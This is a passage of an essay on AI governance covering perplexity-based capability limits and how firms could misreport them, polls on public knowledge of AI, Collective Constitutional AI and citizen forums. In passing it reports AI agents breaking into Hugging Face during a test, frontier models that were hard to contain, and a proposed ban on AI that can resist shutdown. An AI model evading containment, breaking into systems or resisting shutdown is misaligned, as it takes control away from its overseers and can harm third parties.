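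A company could also cheat by making its model report lower probabilities than it actually computes. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, its perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25, but reporting 0.5 instead would raise the perplexity to 2. The model would still rank the same token first every time, so it would be no less capable. Even honest companies would need to agree on how to measure perplexity, because each splits text into tokens differently. If two models both have a total surprise of 500 bits on the same passage, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are about 5.7 and 4. Measuring surprise per character instead of per token would fix this.

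Perplexity is also an awkward measure of how far a model exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models already predicted text better than humans. Those models were plainly not superintelligent, so somebody would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to which level of danger. That requires the kind of test perplexity was supposed to replace.

Kaplan's objections are reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but companies could still agree on limits that combine it with tests of specific abilities. Verifying compliance would be harder because each company would measure its own models. A company could secretly exceed a limit to gain a lead, and its rivals would have no way to find out. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval. Developers in other countries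 could ignore limits that covered only American companies.

### Models the public has not seen

Companies already have models that the public cannot judge. On 24 November Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each had models far more powerful than those they sell, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

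OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that Anthropic is right about internal models.

Axios relied largely on insiders, whose claims outsiders cannot easily check. AI companies can benefit when people believe they have extraordinary unreleased technology, especially when they are raising money. But employees who say their company's models are too dangerous to sell are not obviously helping it, and OpenAI had already stopped training for eleven days because of a model it could not fully contain.

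If the report is accurate, voters and legislators are judging AI by products that lag well behind the best existing models. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can judge that chatbot, but not a model that only a company's staff can use. The gap would grow if companies kept their best models to themselves, because a release triggers most public disclosures. Withholding models would also weaken fire alarms, since customers cannot complain about a model they have never used. The summaries of internal risks that companies send to California would not close the gap, because the public cannot read them.

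Companies could narrow the gap without revealing how their models work. They could publish how capable their best internal model is, what it has done wrong and how many people are allowed to use it. Kaplan's figures are a small step in this direction. But as long as publication is voluntary, a company can stop publishing figures when they become embarrassing, which is when voters and legislators most need to see them.

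## What the public knows about AI and how it has been consulted

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. The full results, in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), show that fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI agents, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many people who answer survey questions about "AI" are probably thinking of products they have used or films they have seen. They have no way to judge models that companies have not released.

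### Use, familiarity and tested knowledge

People can use AI every day, or feel that they know it well, without being able to answer simple questions about it. In Pew's survey, 49 per cent used chatbots, 18 per cent were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one, and 48 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in December 2022. These answers do not show how much people know about AI. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), 330 people rated their technical understanding at an average of 2.82 out of 5, lower than their awareness of what the technology is or what it can do.

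Tests of knowledge are rarer. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions. Mishra (2026) analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?*. Of those surveyed, 86 per cent knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, about half knew that they can make things up, and 39 per cent knew that they learn to write from huge amounts of existing text.

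Only 28 per cent of respondents knew that a chatbot replies by predicting which words should come next. Another 45 per cent thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent thought it followed a script, and 6 per cent thought a human wrote the reply. With four options, random guessing would have produced 25 per cent correct answers, but it would also have spread the wrong answers about evenly. Many people therefore seem to have believed that a chatbot works like a search engine. That belief had some basis in 2025, when several chatbots could search the web before replying, but even after a search the model composed the reply itself and could get it wrong.

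Regular AI users did no better on this question than everyone else, with 27 per cent choosing the right answer. Daily users did slightly better in an April 2026 YouGov survey, in which 41 per cent could identify the abbreviation "LLM" (large language model), compared with 34 per cent of all Americans.

Some mistakes about AI could affect what people think the government should do, while not knowing an abbreviation does little harm. A third of the people Searchlight and Tavern tested thought programmers had written down rules for how a chatbot should write. Someone who believes this may expect a company to fix a dangerous model by deleting a bad rule, and so see little need to test models before release. Contrary to the deficit model, people who learned more would not necessarily worry less, since some of the people most worried about AI build it.

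Many people don't know where organisations use AI. In a British survey of 3,513 people, published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars but only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. Most claimants therefore wouldn't think to complain about it.

### What people say they want

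Large majorities nevertheless want more control over AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 American adults between 24 and 27 September, just before the White House accord.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters polled in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

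The British answers are similar. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey. And 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The EU has given itself that power, but Britain has no general AI law that grants it.

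People agree much less about who should be in charge. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement among American voters on who should regulate AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, people's top choices to decide how AI should develop were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. Yet in Pew's survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. People can consistently want a rule and doubt that the government will write a good one, but politicians cannot derive a detailed policy from these answers.

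### How the question affects the answer

Support for a pause depends heavily on which other options the pollster offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked people whether they supported a pause, while Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of development.

| Poll | What people could support | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 US adults | A temporary pause, proposed by "some experts", on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67 per cent |
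| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025, US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds |
| Wall Street Journal, cited in October 2026, Americans | A pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63 per cent |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, 1,202 US adults | Stopping development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30 per cent |

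Another 47 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll chose to slow development. Some of them would probably have supported a pause if the only alternative had been to oppose it. A campaigner could truthfully say that 77 per cent wanted to slow or stop AI, and an opponent that 70 per cent did not choose to stop it. The poll's margin of error was 3.5 percentage points, but that covers only chance differences in who was sampled. The highest and lowest figures in the table are 37 points apart.

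In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), supporters of Trump's MAGA movement could choose between a pause and letting companies continue while Congress worked on regulations. Only 27 per cent chose the pause, while nearly 55 per cent chose to let companies continue. These supporters are not typical voters, and the second option also let them support regulation without a pause.

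The Wall Street Journal figure has a different problem if the poll asked about AI development and data centres together, because someone who mainly objected to a data centre near their home would have had to give one answer for both. In the CNBC poll, 63 per cent of voters did not want a data centre nearby. Some of this opposition is conditional. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres weakens if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that data centres bring jobs. The reply asking companies to protect consumers and pay their fair share scored 40 points higher than the one calling for construction to be slowed or stopped.

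Quinnipiac's 86 per cent is more reliable than most of these figures because the question mentioned a drawback, but it left out the possibility of falling behind China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 69 per cent in the same poll thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that the poll did not show which goal people put first. The Fox News poll that Balara describes made voters choose, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people like to reject a careful approach, so this question may also exaggerate the majority.

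Question wording matters more when a subject is unfamiliar, because people may form an opinion on the spot. George Bishop and colleagues showed this in Cincinnati in the late 1970s by asking people about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion.

Worry about the speed of AI looks like a real opinion by that test. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 per cent chose it, but 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 64 per cent, from a survey of 2,140 adults that was carried out seven months later and worded the question differently. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in that survey held this view. People can have a view about the speed of AI without knowing how a chatbot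 picks its words. But few of those who want "independent safety standards" can have considered who would write them or what a model would have to do to fail, because the questions didn't cover either point.

### Collective Constitutional AI

A company that wants more detailed guidance can let the public write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its models with a constitution, a list of principles that its staff had written, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The model drafted an answer, criticised it using one of the principles and rewrote it. Further training then rewarded answers that fitted the principles better.

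For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, proposed and voted on rules for an AI model. They used Polis, a website where people can agree or disagree with one another's statements but cannot reply to them. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 each, so most people voted on only a small part of the statements. Software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept statements that both groups tended to support.

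The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible, including to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

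Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, compared their choices with its own rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. It rejected or postponed some other changes that participants favoured.

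### Forums where people discuss AI

Neither exercise was a deliberative forum, since the participants did not hear experts or argue with one another. In a Deliberative Poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a roughly representative sample answers a questionnaire, then reads a briefing that people on different sides have checked, discusses it in small groups, questions a panel of experts, and answers the questionnaire again. Ideally, a similar group that takes no part also answers the questionnaire twice for comparison, which Britain's GM debate lacked.

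Taiwan's government used Stanford University's online version of this method in March 2024, when fraudsters were running advertisements in which AI-generated copies of famous people recommended fake investments. The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and picked about 450 people from those who volunteered. The participants met by video for a day in groups of about ten, with software managing whose turn it was to speak. They supported requiring platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and holding platforms responsible for fraud they let through.

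In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that contains both measures. The forum deserves only part of the credit, because fraud was already a major political issue and the government wanted to act. But if the platforms called the rules censorship, ministers could reply that a cross-section of the public had discussed them and wanted them.

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with technology companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed what agents should be allowed to do on a person's behalf. They were happy for agents to do routine, low-risk tasks but were more cautious about medicine and finance. Many would accept agents in those areas if the agents protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask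 users about their cultural norms instead of assuming them. The companies made no binding promise to follow these preferences.

Such exercises are cheap by the industry's standards. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of consulting the public about AI. The total of $1 million was about 4% of the computing cost of training a model somewhat above the European threshold.

### Values, knowledge and legitimacy

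People who favour public engagement argue that it supplies values that experts lack, supplies knowledge that experts lack, or makes decisions more legitimate.

The argument from values is the best supported. In a 2026 interview that Austin quotes, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. That is a moral judgement, and Dahl would have given Altman's technical expertise no special weight in it. Collective Constitutional AI showed that ordinary people can supply usable principles, including one that Anthropic's staff had left out. But the public constitution kept only what both groups could accept, so it took no side where participants disagreed, for instance about whether an AI model should put the common good above individual liberty. A consultation that looks for agreement therefore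 gives little guidance on the questions that divide people, which are the hardest to decide.

The forums added less knowledge. Indian and American participants probably knew more about their own customs than the engineers did, and people in Taiwan knew what fraudulent advertisements looked like to their intended victims, though the ministry could have learned much of that from complaints to the police. Participants had no knowledge of the dangers of the most capable models comparable to what Cumbrian farmers knew about sheep, because nobody learns from daily life whether a model will deceive its developer.

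A forum's legitimacy depends on who holds it and what happens afterwards. Taiwan's forum led to a vote in an elected parliament, and voters who disliked the law could vote against the parties that passed it. A company that consults the public still makes the decision itself, and people have little reason to trust it with the result. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A company might even use a forum to make its existing plans look democratic.

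### Objections to the forums

Participants know little about AI when they arrive, so whoever writes the briefing can influence what they conclude. Organisers can reduce this influence by having opponents check the briefing and letting participants choose and cross-examine witnesses, as the Cambridge board did. Legislators also depend on experts. But even a fair briefing on AI will leave out whatever only the developers know. The participants of November 2025 could not have asked about strange behaviour in a company's unreleased agents unless someone from the company had told them about it.

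Sponsors also choose the question. Anthropic asked what rules a model should follow, not whether anyone should build a more powerful one. The Stanford forum dealt with agents that act for a user, for which asking the user's approval is a sensible safeguard. That safeguard would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were taking a test and had no user to ask. Anthropic let participants add their own statements, but this helps only within the subject the sponsor has set.

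A better remedy is to let citizens set the agenda. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. This requirement also partly answers the complaint that the results of forums bind nobody. People who give up their weekends to take part can fairly expect a response, even if the results are not binding. Some defenders of forums would not want the results to be binding, since nobody elected the participants and voters cannot remove them.

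The remaining objection is that forums are too slow. Eight months after the Stanford forum, the most urgent problem with agents was one the participants had not discussed. A forum could meet within weeks if an organisation kept a panel of volunteers ready, but it would still struggle to keep up with technical details. Forums can be more useful on questions that change slowly, such as who should bear the risk of an experiment or how much delay people would accept for more safety. Organisers can also start sooner. OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) recommends involving the public early in a technology's development, before its effects become entrenched.

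### Elections and the proposed ban on superintelligence

Some people would leave all this to elections. Every adult citizen can vote, whereas a forum includes only a few hundred people. Politicians can turn public demands into binding law, and they can lose their jobs if they ignore them. AI was a major issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, and Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both parties were running against its expansion.

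The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows that public demands can be written into a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, as people inside the AI industry were warning about the technology's dangers. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would ban developers from creating AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist being shut down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, over two-thirds supported the proposal.

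But Congress had not passed this bill by early December. Elections are also an imprecise way to express a view about AI, because a voter has only one vote, and one who wants a ban may prefer the other candidate's position on taxes or abortion. Labow found that 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found unusually little partisan division on the subject. Its researcher Matt Levendusky thinks this gives either party a chance to win support by convincing people that it has the right approach. Because the parties' supporters differ so little, someone's vote is also currently a poor guide to what they want done about AI.

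A poll also cannot settle how much the bill should ban. The bill would outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that this would make today's AI illegal. Someone who supports a ban on machines that humans cannot shut down may not want to lose the chatbot they use at work. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Legislators could compare the two versions in committee hearings, but they would hear mostly from companies and campaign groups.

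A forum can help a legislature make such a choice without replacing it. Ireland's politicians had avoided changing the country's strict abortion law for years when parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens in 2016. The members heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends, and 64 per cent voted to allow abortion for any reason, in most cases up to a time limit. A parliamentary committee examined their recommendations, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The United States has no national referendums, but Congress could ask a similar assembly which AI systems a ban should cover and promise to vote on its proposals. It would have to promise this before knowing what the assembly would recommend.
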